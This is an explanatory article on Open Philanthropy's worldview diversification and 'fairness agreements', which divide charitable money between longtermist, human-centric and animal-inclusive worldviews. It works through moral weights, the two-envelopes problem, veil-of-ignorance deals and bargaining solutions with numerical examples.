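# Fairness agreements between worldviews in Open Philanthropy's cause prioritization

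## Why Open Philanthropy divided its money between worldviews

Under a fairness agreement, a funder divides its charitable budget between worldviews, or rival views about how to do good. The funder imagines each worldview as a person with separate goals, asks what deal these people would have made before anyone knew which causes offered unusually good opportunities, and moves money between them to match.

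The idea comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces the organization to 2011, when Tuna and Moskovitz were launching their foundation, Good Ventures, and sought advice from GiveWell, which researches the charities that do the most good per dollar. Their joint project was named the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and took its current name in November 2025, by which time it had directed over $4 billion. It still works closely with Good Ventures. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) put their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations alone at $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

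Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, wrote the posts that set out worldview diversification, the policy of putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credits him with the idea. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left in April 2024.

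*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable moral, empirical and methodological beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving. These beliefs are hard to separate. Someone who would spend most of a fortune on farm animals may have unusual views about what chickens feel, what people owe to chickens, or how far to trust a rough calculation, and probably has some mixture of these.

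Three worldviews mattered most by January 2018, when Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's update on choosing between causes. A longtermist funder judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-term future for civilization. Karnofsky tied this to two beliefs. One is that creating a happy person counts for at least 1% as much as giving a good life to someone who would otherwise have had a poor one. The other is that people can sensibly reason about philanthropy's effect on the size and happiness of civilization in the distant future. The other two worldviews are both near-termist, meaning that a funder looks at the good a grant does over roughly the next fifty years. The human-centric one gives animals no weight, while the animal-inclusive one gives at least 1% of the moral weight of a human to most of the fish, birds and mammals that grants could help. Karnofsky saw little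 need to split longtermism the same way because he thought a single measure, the odds of civilization reaching a robust and enlightened state, would serve both versions.

The funder has since revised its list of worldviews. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four, including scientific and technological progress as a separate worldview.

### One scale for every grant

Under what Karnofsky called the default approach, a funder estimates every grant's value on a common measure, such as lives improved per dollar, and funds the highest-ranked grants first. But the ranking can depend almost entirely on one input that nobody knows how to set.

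Karnofsky illustrated this in 2016 with two estimates. GiveWell put the cost of saving a year of human life through the Against Malaria Foundation at about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each. For someone who values a hen-year as much as a human year, the hen campaigns are about 10,000 times as cost-effective. If a hen-year is worth 1% of a human year, they are still 100 times as cost-effective, and if it is worth nothing, they achieve nothing. The two options are about equally cost-effective only if a hen-year is worth about one ten-thousandth of a human year, and there is no particular reason to expect that value.

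Averaging over the uncertainty softens this only slightly. In the example from the 2018 Open Philanthropy update, a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. The expected weight is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%. Helping 300,000 chickens is then worth as much as helping 1,500 humans, so a grant that does this beats one for 1,000 humans. If the grant reached only 100,000 chickens, it would be worth as much as helping 500 humans and would lose. But with a weight of 0.5%, the 2016 estimates make the hen campaigns 50 times as good as the malaria charity, so the funder gives nearly all its money to hens despite thinking there is a 50% chance that they don't matter.

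Longtermism can dominate the other two worldviews in the same way. Karnofsky gave himself a more than 10% chance of eventually concluding that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than the number of lives saved today would suggest. Weighted by that probability, the multiplier is still at least 100 billion.

He expected practical harm from giving all the money to either worldview. Few organizations worked on cost-effective animal welfare, so funding only that work would have made Open Philanthropy's hopes of influencing other donors depend on the success of a small and idiosyncratic field. A purely longtermist portfolio would have consisted mostly of grants whose effects nobody could observe, which would have made it hard to learn from them.

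Some of the default approach's verdicts also look wrong. Karnofsky imagined a world in which cage-free work ordinarily improves 1,000 chicken-years per dollar and the best human charities improve one human-year for $500. If a chicken-year counts for 0.5% as much as a human-year, the cage-free work does 2,500 times as much good. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human-years for $1 million, and that nobody else will pay for. This is 1,000 times better than the usual human-centric grant but less than half as good as more money for hens. A funder following the default approach therefore turns it down. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it. His "outlier opportunities" principle is that a funder should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good according to one plausible worldview to get a huge and unusual amount according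 to another. A defender of the default approach can reply that this intuition fails to take the 0.5% seriously, because if that weight is right, the money would do more good for the hens.

### Fixing the human or fixing the chicken

The 0.5% depends on a choice that is easy to miss, namely measuring everything in human lives. In what Karnofsky called comparison method A, the value of an improved human life stays fixed and the value of an improved chicken life varies with the worldview. In method B the chicken stays fixed. An improved human life is then worth 100 chicken lives on the animal-inclusive view and some astronomical number on the human-centric view. With a billion standing in for the astronomical number, and the same even odds as before, the two methods give:

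| | If animal-inclusive (50%) | If human-centric (50%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A: value of a chicken, with a human fixed at 1 | 0.01 | 0.000000001 | about 0.005 |
| Method B: value of a human, with a chicken fixed at 1 | 100 | 1,000,000,000 | about 500,000,000 |

Under method A a human is worth 200 chickens, and under method B about 500 million. The grant for 300,000 chickens therefore beats the grant for 1,000 humans under A but loses under B by a factor of more than a million, even though both methods use the same ratios with the same probabilities. The reversal happens because the average of a ratio, E[c/h], differs from the reciprocal of the average of its inverse, 1/E[h/c], whenever the ratio is uncertain. Modest credences are enough to produce the reversal. As Karnofsky noted, a 10% probability on the animal-inclusive view would probably send a great deal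 of money to animals under method A, and a 10% probability on the human-centric view has much the same effect under method B as certainty in that view.

Karnofsky found A more intuitive because it fits the thought that more value is at stake in the world if animals count. But he could find no clear principle for choosing it, and concluded that the two worldviews might be incommensurable, meaning that there is no exchange rate between their values.

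How badly this damages the default approach depends on what the funder is uncertain about. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*, an overview of work at the research group Rethink Priorities, includes an example from Brian Tomasik that doesn't need astronomical numbers. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping two elephants is worth twice as much as helping one human if the species count equally, but half as much if value depends on neuron count. If both views are equally likely, helping the elephants is worth 1.25 times as much on average when the value of helping the human is held fixed, but helping the human is worth 1.25 times as much when the value of helping the elephants is held fixed. Tomasik argues that different moral theories have no common unit, so we shouldn't average across them.

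The overview defends fixing the human value, at least for Rethink Priorities' own estimates of animal welfare. People know how bad a pricked finger feels whatever scientists later learn about neurons and pain, so the human value can stay fixed while the estimate for chickens changes. That seems right for uncertainty about facts, and the Rethink Priorities estimates mostly concern facts, since they assume that pleasure and pain are what matter and measure how much of each an animal can feel. Karnofsky had already conceded this point in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy update by accepting the default approach for doubts about whether animals are conscious. The human-centric view he wanted to protect rests on other grounds, such as special obligations to other humans. Knowing how a pricked finger feels doesn't help anyone weigh such an obligation against a hen's pain. Coefficient Giving still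 treats incommensurability as its most compelling reason to diversify, though it acknowledges that the position is controversial.

Other people are human-centric because they distrust moral weights that consist largely of guesswork. They had some reason to, since even the researcher who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on which beings deserve moral concern was not comfortable publishing rough guesses at the relative weights of different animals. The default approach handles this distrust by assigning it a probability and running the calculation, which is the procedure in dispute. It treats near-termists who are suspicious of speculation about the far future the same way, since a highly speculative figure for the value of future generations then decides the result. Karnofsky called this question-begging, and he knew of no method that would be fair both to the possibility that the distrust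 is justified and to the possibility that it isn't. Throwing out the calculation would side with the skeptics, but giving each camp some of the money at least avoids choosing between them.

### Spreading the money to do more good

A funder who rejects all of this, and thinks that every kind of good is comparable, may still have a reason to diversify. In 2016 Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities, and that beyond this point ten times the money would do only about twice the good. (He saw no such drop-off for cash transfers to the global poor.)

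A footnote in the Open Philanthropy post uses an example with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If X is the good that a given sum does under any of the other nine, spending that sum on each of the ten yields 5X + 9X = 14X. Spending the entire amount on the best one yields only 2 × 5X = 10X, because ten times the money does only twice as much good there. Spreading the money therefore does 1.4 times as much good, even though the funder knows which worldview is best.

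The case for spreading money is stronger if the funder's estimates may be wrong. Suppose that one of the ten is really worth 1,000X, though nobody knows which, and another is worth nothing. A funder who spreads money across all ten is certain to fund the most valuable one and gets at least 1,008X, while a funder who concentrates on one has a one-in-ten chance of having picked it and expects about 208X.

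Without such mistakes, spreading does better only if the best worldview is moderately better than the others. If it is k times as good, the totals are k + 9 for spreading and 2k for concentrating, so concentrating does better once k passes 9. Karnofsky accepted that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. This limit is awkward because the default approach produces leads of that size for hens and for the far future. He answered that, all things considered, he thought the plausible worldviews had broadly similar expected value, though he admitted that he found this kind of uncertainty difficult to model formally. For someone who doesn't share that judgment, the remaining reasons to divide the money are incommensurability and the practical benefits.

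### The even split and its refinements

If there is no common unit for comparing worldviews, a funder can divide its money between them instead. The simple option in the 2018 Open Philanthropy update was to split the capital into two equal buckets, each spent by the standards of one worldview. One half would go to helping as many humans as possible, and the other to doing the most good with animals included. This treats the worldviews like two people who have irreconcilable goals and share a bank account. It keeps the organization active in several fields, and the rare-disease treatment gets its million dollars.

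Karnofsky called the even split between worldviews "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty". It gives as much money to a worldview the funder barely believes as to one it nearly accepts. Each share also depends on how the funder counts worldviews. Longtermism receives half the money if near-termism counts as one worldview and a third if it counts as two.

Karnofsky listed several ways to improve on it. The most straightforward is to weight the buckets by credence, perhaps by the probability that the funder would endorse each worldview after long reflection. Another is to consider the total value at stake. Suppose worldview A has 80% credence and worldview B has 20%, but B's opportunities, if B is correct, are 1,000 times as good as A's would be if A is correct. B's opportunities then have 250 times the expected value of A's, which is an argument for giving B more than a fifth of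 the money. But that comparison requires a common unit of value, and the money was split because the worldviews lack one. Karnofsky acknowledged the difficulty and expected to end up in between, giving more money to the worldviews that the default approach favors, but not nearly all of it. There are also practical reasons to add some further buckets. For example, a standing program in scientific research helps a funder recognize promising science whichever worldview it serves.

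Even well-chosen shares can waste money if they stay fixed. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) pointed out that a simple version of the policy may miss Pareto improvements, meaning changes that give strictly better outcomes. Trading between worldviews could probably capture them, but Sempere considers such trading a hack and suspects that the flaw is a sign of deeper problems with diversification.

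Karnofsky had proposed trades of this kind in 2018, under the heading of deals and fairness agreements. If the worldviews are like people with different goals, each could accept less money when its opportunities are poor in return for more when they are outstanding. A fairness agreement applies such a deal after the fact, as if the parties had made it behind a veil of ignorance, before they could know which of them would have the good opportunities.

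## How a fairness agreement works

Karnofsky first used a veil of ignorance in 2016, in an argument for diversification in general. He asked readers of Open Philanthropy's blog to imagine people whose values differ so deeply that no amount of learning or reflection would make them agree. Some care as much about animals as about people, and others don't care about animals at all. They negotiate over how they will use their resources before any of them knows how much each will have.

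They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the rest will put some of it into each person's favorite cause, up to some point of diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that ten times the money does only twice the good, so the rich person would give up only about half the good they could have done, while everyone else would end up far better off.

Suppose one of ten people will get $10 million and the others nothing. Spending $1 million on a cause does one unit of good by its supporter's standards, and spending $10 million does two. Without an agreement, each person has a one-in-ten chance of doing two units of good, so each expects 0.2. With the agreement, every cause gets $1 million no matter who gets rich, so each person is certain of one unit. This fivefold gain comes entirely from diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, everyone would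 expect one unit either way, and a person who cared only about expected good would have no reason to sign.

Karnofsky offered this only as a rough outline. He suggested additions, such as a rule that the rich person should invest more in neglected causes, where money can be more transformative. He also acknowledged that his setup differs from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's version, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their class, their talents or their own idea of a good life. Karnofsky's negotiators know what they value but not how much money they will have.

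### A deal about the state of the world

In 2018 Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to another unknown, the risk that civilization will permanently collapse, through extinction or otherwise, in the next 100 years. In the example Open Philanthropy published, a longtermist and a near-termist agree that longtermist buckets will get more than their original allocation if the risk seems to exceed X%, and that near-termist buckets will if it seems to be below Y%. Karnofsky didn't give values for X and Y, but he thought it easy to imagine a pair that would leave both sides better off in expectation.

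In a fairness agreement, the funder imagines a deal that the longtermist and near-termist sides made before they knew anything about the major global catastrophic risks, then uses what it knows today to "enforce" it. If the risks are larger than someone might reasonably have expected before looking into them, longtermist work gets more money, and if they are smaller, near-termist work does.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave an extreme example in a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Three people, one for each worldview, each receive a third of the money before they know any relevant facts. They then learn that the biggest threat to humanity is an asteroid strike, with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone. Cotra thought it would feel unfair for the longtermist to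 keep a third of the money, because a longtermist would probably have agreed beforehand to take less money in very safe worlds in exchange for more in dangerous ones.

Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested an even starker case, in which an animal-inclusive near-termist and a human-centric one wake up in a world without nonhuman animals. The animal-inclusive one loses almost nothing by handing over the money, since they could only spend it on humans anyway. In return, that person could have asked for more money in the worlds that do contain animals.

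### An example with numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a longtermist and a near-termist have $50 each. The world is equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk, and neither of them knows which it is. A dollar of longtermist spending does 4 units of good in the high-risk world, where there is more danger to reduce, and 1 unit in the low-risk world. A dollar of near-termist spending does 1 unit of good in either world, but it is a different kind of unit, and nobody knows how to convert between the two.

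Without a deal, the longtermist expects 0.5 × (50 × 4) + 0.5 × (50 × 1) = 125 units, and the near-termist expects 50. They then agree that the longtermist gets $80 of the $100 if the world is high-risk and nothing if it is low-risk.

| | High-risk world | Low-risk world | Expected good, in own units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longtermist, no deal | $50 | $50 | 125 |
| Longtermist, with deal | $80 | $0 | 160 |
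| Near-termist, no deal | $50 | $50 | 50 |
| Near-termist, with deal | $20 | $100 | 60 |

Both now expect to do more good by their own standards, even though neither world has more money and they agree about the odds. The near-termist gives up $30 in one world for $50 in another that is just as likely. The longtermist gives up $50 in the low-risk world, where a dollar does 1 unit of good, and gets $30 in the high-risk world, where it does 4. Both sides would also benefit from any other deal in which the longtermist gains G dollars in the high-risk world and gives up L dollars in the low-risk one, as long as L is more than G but less than 4G.

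Getting nothing in the low-risk world is harsh for the longtermist if the first dollars spent on a cause do the most good. Suppose that good grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good. The longtermist then expects about 17.7 units without a deal and 17.9 with this one, which is only a small gain. A milder deal gives the longtermist $65 in the high-risk world and $30 in the low-risk one. Compared with no deal, it raises the longtermist's expectation to about 18.9 and the near-termist's from 7.07 to 7.14.

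The initial even split is an assumption. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty*, develop a bargaining approach that instead supports dividing the money in proportion to credence in each worldview, as many philanthropists roughly do.

These calculations don't require an exchange rate between the two kinds of good, because each side only compares its own prospects with and without the deal. If we multiply all the longtermist's numbers by 1,000, the first deal raises the longtermist's expectation from 125,000 to 160,000, which is still a 28% gain, and the near-termist's numbers don't change. A funder who thinks the worldviews are incommensurable can therefore still use the method.

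A worldview also doesn't get extra money just because its stakes are large. Suppose a longtermist dollar did 4 million units of good in both worlds. Neither the longtermist nor the near-termist would then give up more than a dollar in one world for a dollar in the other, so they would have nothing to trade. A longtermist who wants a larger share has to show that money does more good in this world than in others that seemed possible, perhaps because the risks are unusually high or unusually easy to reduce. Even that isn't enough if near-termist money also does more good in this world, to the same degree, because then both sides want their money in the same world. Karnofsky suggested that a funder could treat "total value at stake" as a kind of fairness agreement, but on this arithmetic that works only if the parties start out unsure how much is at stake.

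Even when stakes vary, the gains from an agreement are limited. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper about deals that people might make before AI transforms the world, gives an example involving Ava and Ben. There is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, and Ava thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values them equally either way. Each will have 50 units of resources whether or not the theory is correct. Ben gives Ava all 50 of the units he would have if the theory is correct, in exchange for 6 of the units she would have if it isn't. His expected value rises from 50 to 50.4, and hers rises from 545 to about 1,040.

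Ava can't do much better than this, because Ben has nothing more to sell her. In a large market she could bet everything she has on the theory, but her gain would still be limited to about 10 times (one divided by the theory's probability), even if she thinks the stakes are 10^100 times as high when the theory is correct. Under the default approach, she would get all the money with a multiplier that large.

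### Budgets that stay fixed from year to year

Similar gains are available across time. Sempere thought a simple version of worldview diversification could miss these Pareto improvements. He considered a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year, and asked what its choices imply about how much it values each one. He called units of good in one cause greens and units in the other reds. Suppose the funder pays for 10 greens instead of 2 reds at the same cost. That choice makes sense only if a green is worth more than 0.2 reds. If the funder also pays for 3 reds instead of 5 greens at the same cost, that choice makes sense only if a green is worth less than 0.6 reds.

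The next year, green opportunities get worse and red ones get better, but the budgets stay the same. Say the funder now pays for 4 greens and turns down 5 reds. That makes sense only if a green is worth more than 1.25 reds, which contradicts its choice a year earlier. If it had bought the 5 greens instead of the 3 reds in the first year, and the 5 reds instead of the 4 greens in the second, it would have had one more green and two more reds for the same money.

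A defender of fixed budgets might reply that these trades would never happen, because people with each worldview always think their own cause does the most good per dollar. Longtermists and near-termists, for example, wouldn't want to pay for each other's projects.

This does block some bargains. For example, two people with equal budgets could pool their money on a project that is neither one's favorite. If returns are constant, both gain only if each thinks the project is more than half as good as their favorite, and few projects will be that good to both a longtermist and someone who wants to help chickens. But in Sempere's case, nobody has to like the other side's projects. The supporter of red lends money in the first year, gets it back in the second, and spends all of it on red. The longtermist and the near-termist likewise spent all their money on their own causes, and only exchanged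 money in one possible world for money in another.

Open Philanthropy had already partly addressed timing by defining its buckets as shares of total capital, with separate standards for when to spend and when to save. If a bucket had poor opportunities one year, Open Philanthropy could save that bucket's money for better ones. Sempere quoted the passage about separate standards as a sign that Open Philanthropy had the problem, but most of the problem disappears if each bucket's spending can shift between years.

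 Saving can't move money between possible worlds, though, so the case for that kind of trade stands.

Sempere also objected that negotiated exchange rates would depend on arbitrary factors such as each side's bargaining position and stubbornness. He suspected that a funder would satisfy its preferences better by directly estimating how much it values each outcome. He conceded that this wasn't yet possible, since such estimates were only nascent for animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work, but he thought Open Philanthropy could develop better ones for less than $10 million. This is good advice for a funder who thinks the right exchange rate exists and is hard to find, but it doesn't help a funder who suspects that no right rate exists.

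### A deal that nobody made

If the funder in the example learns that the world is high-risk and moves $30 from near-termist to longtermist work, the near-termist can object that they never agreed to the move.

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all." Suppose I don't know on Monday what my painting is worth, and would sell it to you for $100. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have accepted on Monday. Dworkin distinguished a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what they know when they choose, from their actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. A deal can serve my antecedent interest without giving anyone a good reason to hold me to it once I know more.

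Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to some other reason why an outcome is fair. If two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short, they should throw the hand in. The player who was about to win would have agreed to this before the game, but they should do it because it is obviously fair and sensible. Rawls defended his own device in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant it to help people work out what they already think is fair, not to create new obligations. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, notes that both men used hypothetical reasoning in their conceptions of justice.

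Another difference is that I own my painting before anyone proposes a sale, whereas no worldview owns half of the foundation's money. All of it belongs to the funder, and the even split is as imaginary as the deal. If a near-termist objects that nobody agreed to the $80, the same objection applies to the $50.

This answers the charge of coercion, but the funder still needs a reason to care what the worldviews would have wanted when they knew less. Once the funder knows the world is high-risk, the deal helps only one side, so mutual gain can't be the whole reason. A better reason is that the funder faces many such questions and can adopt one policy for all of them. If that policy reliably moves money toward whichever worldview has surprisingly good opportunities, each worldview can expect to gain overall, even if it loses on some questions. This argument is weaker if one question, such as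 the level of extinction risk, decides most of the budget.

### Deals made in advance

Dworkin's objection doesn't apply if the parties actually make the deal before they learn the facts. Cotra suggested doing this with open questions about AI. The worldviews could agree now that longtermists will get more money if the risk from AI turns out to be larger or easier to reduce than it currently seems.

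People can only make such deals while they are still uncertain. Forethought compares them to insurance, which nobody can buy for a house after lightning has struck it. In one of the paper's examples, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining control of 10,000 units of resources, and the loser keeps 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so each would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units instead of the gamble. That leaves 9,800 units for them to divide. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, this surplus falls to about 6,000, and at 99% to less than 900.

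If the longtermist and the near-termist already think there is a 99% chance that the world is high-risk, the near-termist will want at least $99 in the low-risk world for every dollar given up in the high-risk one. The longtermist has only $50 to offer in the low-risk world, so the near-termist will give up at most about 50 cents in the high-risk one. A funder who has already studied the risks therefore can't gain much from a new deal about them, which is why Karnofsky placed his imagined deal in the past.

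Early deals are risky because people may make them before they have thought carefully enough. Someone might sign away future resources and later realize that their reasoning was poor, even given what they knew at the time. Forethought suggests safeguards such as limiting how much people can stake and allowing deals to be voided if they were clearly unwise when made.

When the parties are separate donors, they also have to trust each other to pay. Suppose a global health donor lends money to a group that works on AI risk. If a new pandemic threat has appeared by the time repayment is due, the group might not repay because it sincerely believes that fighting the threat matters more than keeping its promise. A wager can fail because the loser runs out of money. If the group bets that AI will advance quickly and AI stalls, its own donors may leave just when it has to pay. Courts may not help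 much. Forethought notes that most common-law jurisdictions generally don't let people sign over future income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can put money in escrow before they have it.

A single funder avoids most of these problems because it holds all the money and can enforce a deal by changing the budget. At Open Philanthropy, the funders of Good Ventures had the final say over dividing the capital. But a funder who acts for both sides can also call any change of mind a deal. One check is to ask what the worldview that gained money would have given up if the facts had turned out differently. For example, if a funder gives longtermists more money because the risks look high, it should be able to say how much they would have lost if the risks had looked low.

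## Choosing the starting point and the terms of the deal

A funder must decide which worlds initially seemed possible before it can say what longtermists would have lost in a safer one. These initial expectations are the prior, and facts are good or bad news for a worldview only relative to it.

In the example with two equally likely worlds, a longtermist dollar does 4 units of good in the high-risk world and 1 in the low-risk world, and the longtermist gets $80 of the $100 in the high-risk world and nothing in the other. Suppose instead that the alternative to the high-risk world was an even more dangerous one, where a longtermist dollar would do 16 units. Both sides would gain from the same kind of deal, but the longtermist would now get the $80 in the more dangerous world and nothing in the high-risk one. The high-risk world itself is unchanged, so the longtermist loses the $80 there only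 because the prior is different.

Cotra found the basic idea of fairness agreements compelling, but this problem made her reluctant to put too much money into them.

### What the worldviews expected

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked why the parties couldn't know the actual state of the world but not which side they would be on. Cotra answered that they would then have to judge which worldview was doing better on its own terms, and comparing those results requires a common measure of good, which the funder lacks. She would instead withhold some information about the world from the parties and ask what someone with each worldview would have expected a dollar to achieve. The longtermist would estimate the chance of saving the world per dollar, and the others would estimate the number of hens helped or years of human life preserved.

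One option is to imagine a deal made when philanthropy first became significant, perhaps in the 1800s, and ask when each worldview would have wanted its money. The human-centric worldview might have chosen the 1910s or the 1950s, when extreme poverty was worse and international communication already made it possible to help. The other two worldviews would probably have chosen roughly the present. A funder who followed this deal today would give less to global poverty. But Open Philanthropy had no money to give in the 1950s, so the human-centric worldview would get less now in exchange for earlier funding it never received.

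Factory farming is harder to judge. It causes a horrifying amount of suffering, but the animal-inclusive worldview should get extra money for this only if the amount is surprising. Cotra asked whether someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who knew the incentives to build such farms should have expected about this much suffering.

Cotra's favorite option for the starting point was what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy thought when they were starting out, around 2010. If they were then surprised by how easy it was to help chickens, they should put more money into animals. With this starting point, animals can gain funding because helping them turns out to be cheap, even if everyone already knew how many were suffering.

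The choice of starting point also changes the verdict on existential risk, the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe. Someone in the 1800s would probably be shocked to learn that people could destroy civilization with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. By 2010 those dangers were familiar, so longtermists would have to point to something newer, such as faster progress in AI or how few people were working on the risks.

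Wiblin thought it strange to privilege the views that a few staff members held in 2010. Those staff members were real, so their expectations are easier to recover than those of an imaginary Victorian. But if two causes are equally good today, using those expectations gives more money to the one that the staff had underestimated than to one whose supporters had described it accurately from the start.

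### A deal made at the beginning of the universe

Cotra also considered a deal made before anyone knew how much matter and energy the universe would contain. The longtermist she had in mind thinks more happy people make a better world. To this longtermist, everything is ten times as important in a universe ten times as big, so they would give up money in small universes for more in large ones. Our universe seems big, but it could have been much bigger.

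She compared the problem to the St. Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payout (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4, then 1/8 × $8), and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected payout is infinite. Yet the player has a 7/8 chance of winning $8 or less.

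Suppose the size of the universe follows the same odds, with a 1/2 chance of size 2, a 1/4 chance of size 4, and so on, up to 20 possible sizes (ignoring the one-in-a-million chance left over). The good a longtermist does is the size of the universe times the share of the budget they control. Controlling half the budget in every universe has an expected value of 10. Controlling all of it in the 11 largest universes and none in the nine smallest has an expected value of 11, so the longtermist would accept that deal. But the universe has a 99.8% chance of being one of the nine smallest, in which case the longtermist controls none of the budget.

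With 40 possible universe sizes, the longtermist would give up the 19 smallest. If there is no largest size, the longtermist would give up any particular universe, including ours, in exchange for full control in all the bigger ones.

Wei Dai described a similar argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of happiness, might act as if they had traded away influence in this universe for influence in universes with far more resources. Dai added that a total utilitarian may not accept this reasoning.

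The argument also depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the universe gets larger. Cotra later agreed with a reader that it works only if the prior gives the universe an infinite expected size. Suppose each size is a quarter as likely as the one before, with probabilities of 3/4 for size 2, 3/16 for size 4, and so on. The expected size is then 3, and the smallest universe accounts for half of it. If the longtermist gave up the smallest universe for full control in all the others, they would only break even, and they would lose by giving up any more.

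The reader also pointed out that an infinite universe might contain many civilizations, each with only finite influence. Cotra agreed that the value one can affect is what must be infinite in expectation, but thought a single civilization might still have an infinite impact in such a universe.

Even with an infinite expectation, the argument shows only what the longtermist would accept. The near-termist in this example doesn't care how big the universe is, and would break even on a deal that gave them the whole budget in the smallest universe and gave the longtermist the whole budget in every other. The money in a medium-sized universe would go to the longtermist under this deal but to the near-termist under the one the longtermist would accept, so the funder still needs a rule for choosing between the two deals.

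Cotra thought it was fair to take some money from longtermists on this basis, but she didn't want to leave them with nothing. She suggested that perhaps a quarter of all the money should follow fairness considerations. Most of that quarter would follow the less ambitious priors, and the rest would depend on the beginning of time. She wanted to combine this with allocating money by credence and favoring the worldview with the most at stake.

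### Opportunities already seen

A more modest prior consists of the opportunities a funder has come across so far. Cotra therefore saw the outlier opportunities principle as a particularly easy version of a fairness agreement. Karnofsky's rare-disease treatment qualifies because it is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual human-centric grant, while funding it diverts only 1% of a $100 million budget from hens.

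Karnofsky was unsure how to apply the principle in practice. In the Open Philanthropy update, he suggested that the first money a funder spends on any worldview might often qualify, up to the minimum needed to hire staff, find the very best grants and guide other donors. He considered this highly debatable in any given case.

The principle also favors worldviews whose opportunities vary a lot. If every cage-free campaign improves 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, none of them is an outlier, no matter how good they all are.

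Wiblin worried about worldviews that are too easy to satisfy. Someone who believes that helping just one person is fantastically good could help one person and declare a huge success, and it seems wrong to reward this with more money. Cotra replied that a worldview has to pass a separate test before it can be part of any fairness agreement. Open Philanthropy looks for worldviews based on helping others impartially, in which it matters how many are helped, so it excludes the view that charity begins at home. Cotra could imagine including a worldview focused on economic growth. One focused on improving civic institutions also appealed to her, but she thought it should probably be excluded.

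The arithmetic of a deal also gives some protection against a worldview on which every dollar is enormously valuable in every possible world. Its opportunities in this world are no better than expected, so they don't entitle it to extra money. But it could still gain when another worldview's opportunities turn out to be poor, and it could receive a share of the money before any trading starts, so the funder has to decide which worldviews to include.

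### Which deal to enforce

Once the funder has chosen a prior, many deals may still benefit both sides. In the example with the high-risk and low-risk worlds, the most efficient deals give the longtermist nothing in the low-risk world and between $62.50 and $100 in the high-risk one. At $62.50 the near-termist gets all the benefit, and at $100 the longtermist does. Karnofsky was undecided about how to choose among these deals, but he named three ideas that might help.

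The first is minimax relative concession, which the philosopher David Gauthier proposed in *Morals by agreement* (1986). Each side starts by claiming the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. The longtermist claims 200 units of expected good, a gain of 75 over having no deal, and the near-termist claims 68.75, a gain of 18.75. They can't both have this much, so each must give up some fraction of the gain it claimed. Gauthier's rule makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. Here each side gives up half, and the longtermist gets $81.25 in the high-risk world.

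Variance normalization instead rescales each worldview's values so that they vary equally across the available options, then chooses the option with the highest total. If every way of dividing the money in the two worlds is equally likely, the longtermist's expected good has a standard deviation of about 59.5 units and the near-termist's about 20.4. Giving the longtermist another dollar in the high-risk world raises their expected good by 2 units, or 0.034 standard deviations, and lowers the near-termist's by half a unit, or 0.024 standard deviations. The longtermist should therefore get all the money in that world. In the low-risk world, the longtermist would gain only 0.008 standard deviations and the near-termist would still lose 0.024, so the near-termist should get all the money there.

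| | Longtermist's money, high-risk world | Longtermist's money, low-risk world | Longtermist's expected good | Near-termist's expected good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | $50 | $50 | 125 | 50 |
| Minimax relative concession | $81.25 | $0 | 162.5 | 59.4 |
| Variance normalization | $100 | $0 | 200 | 50 |

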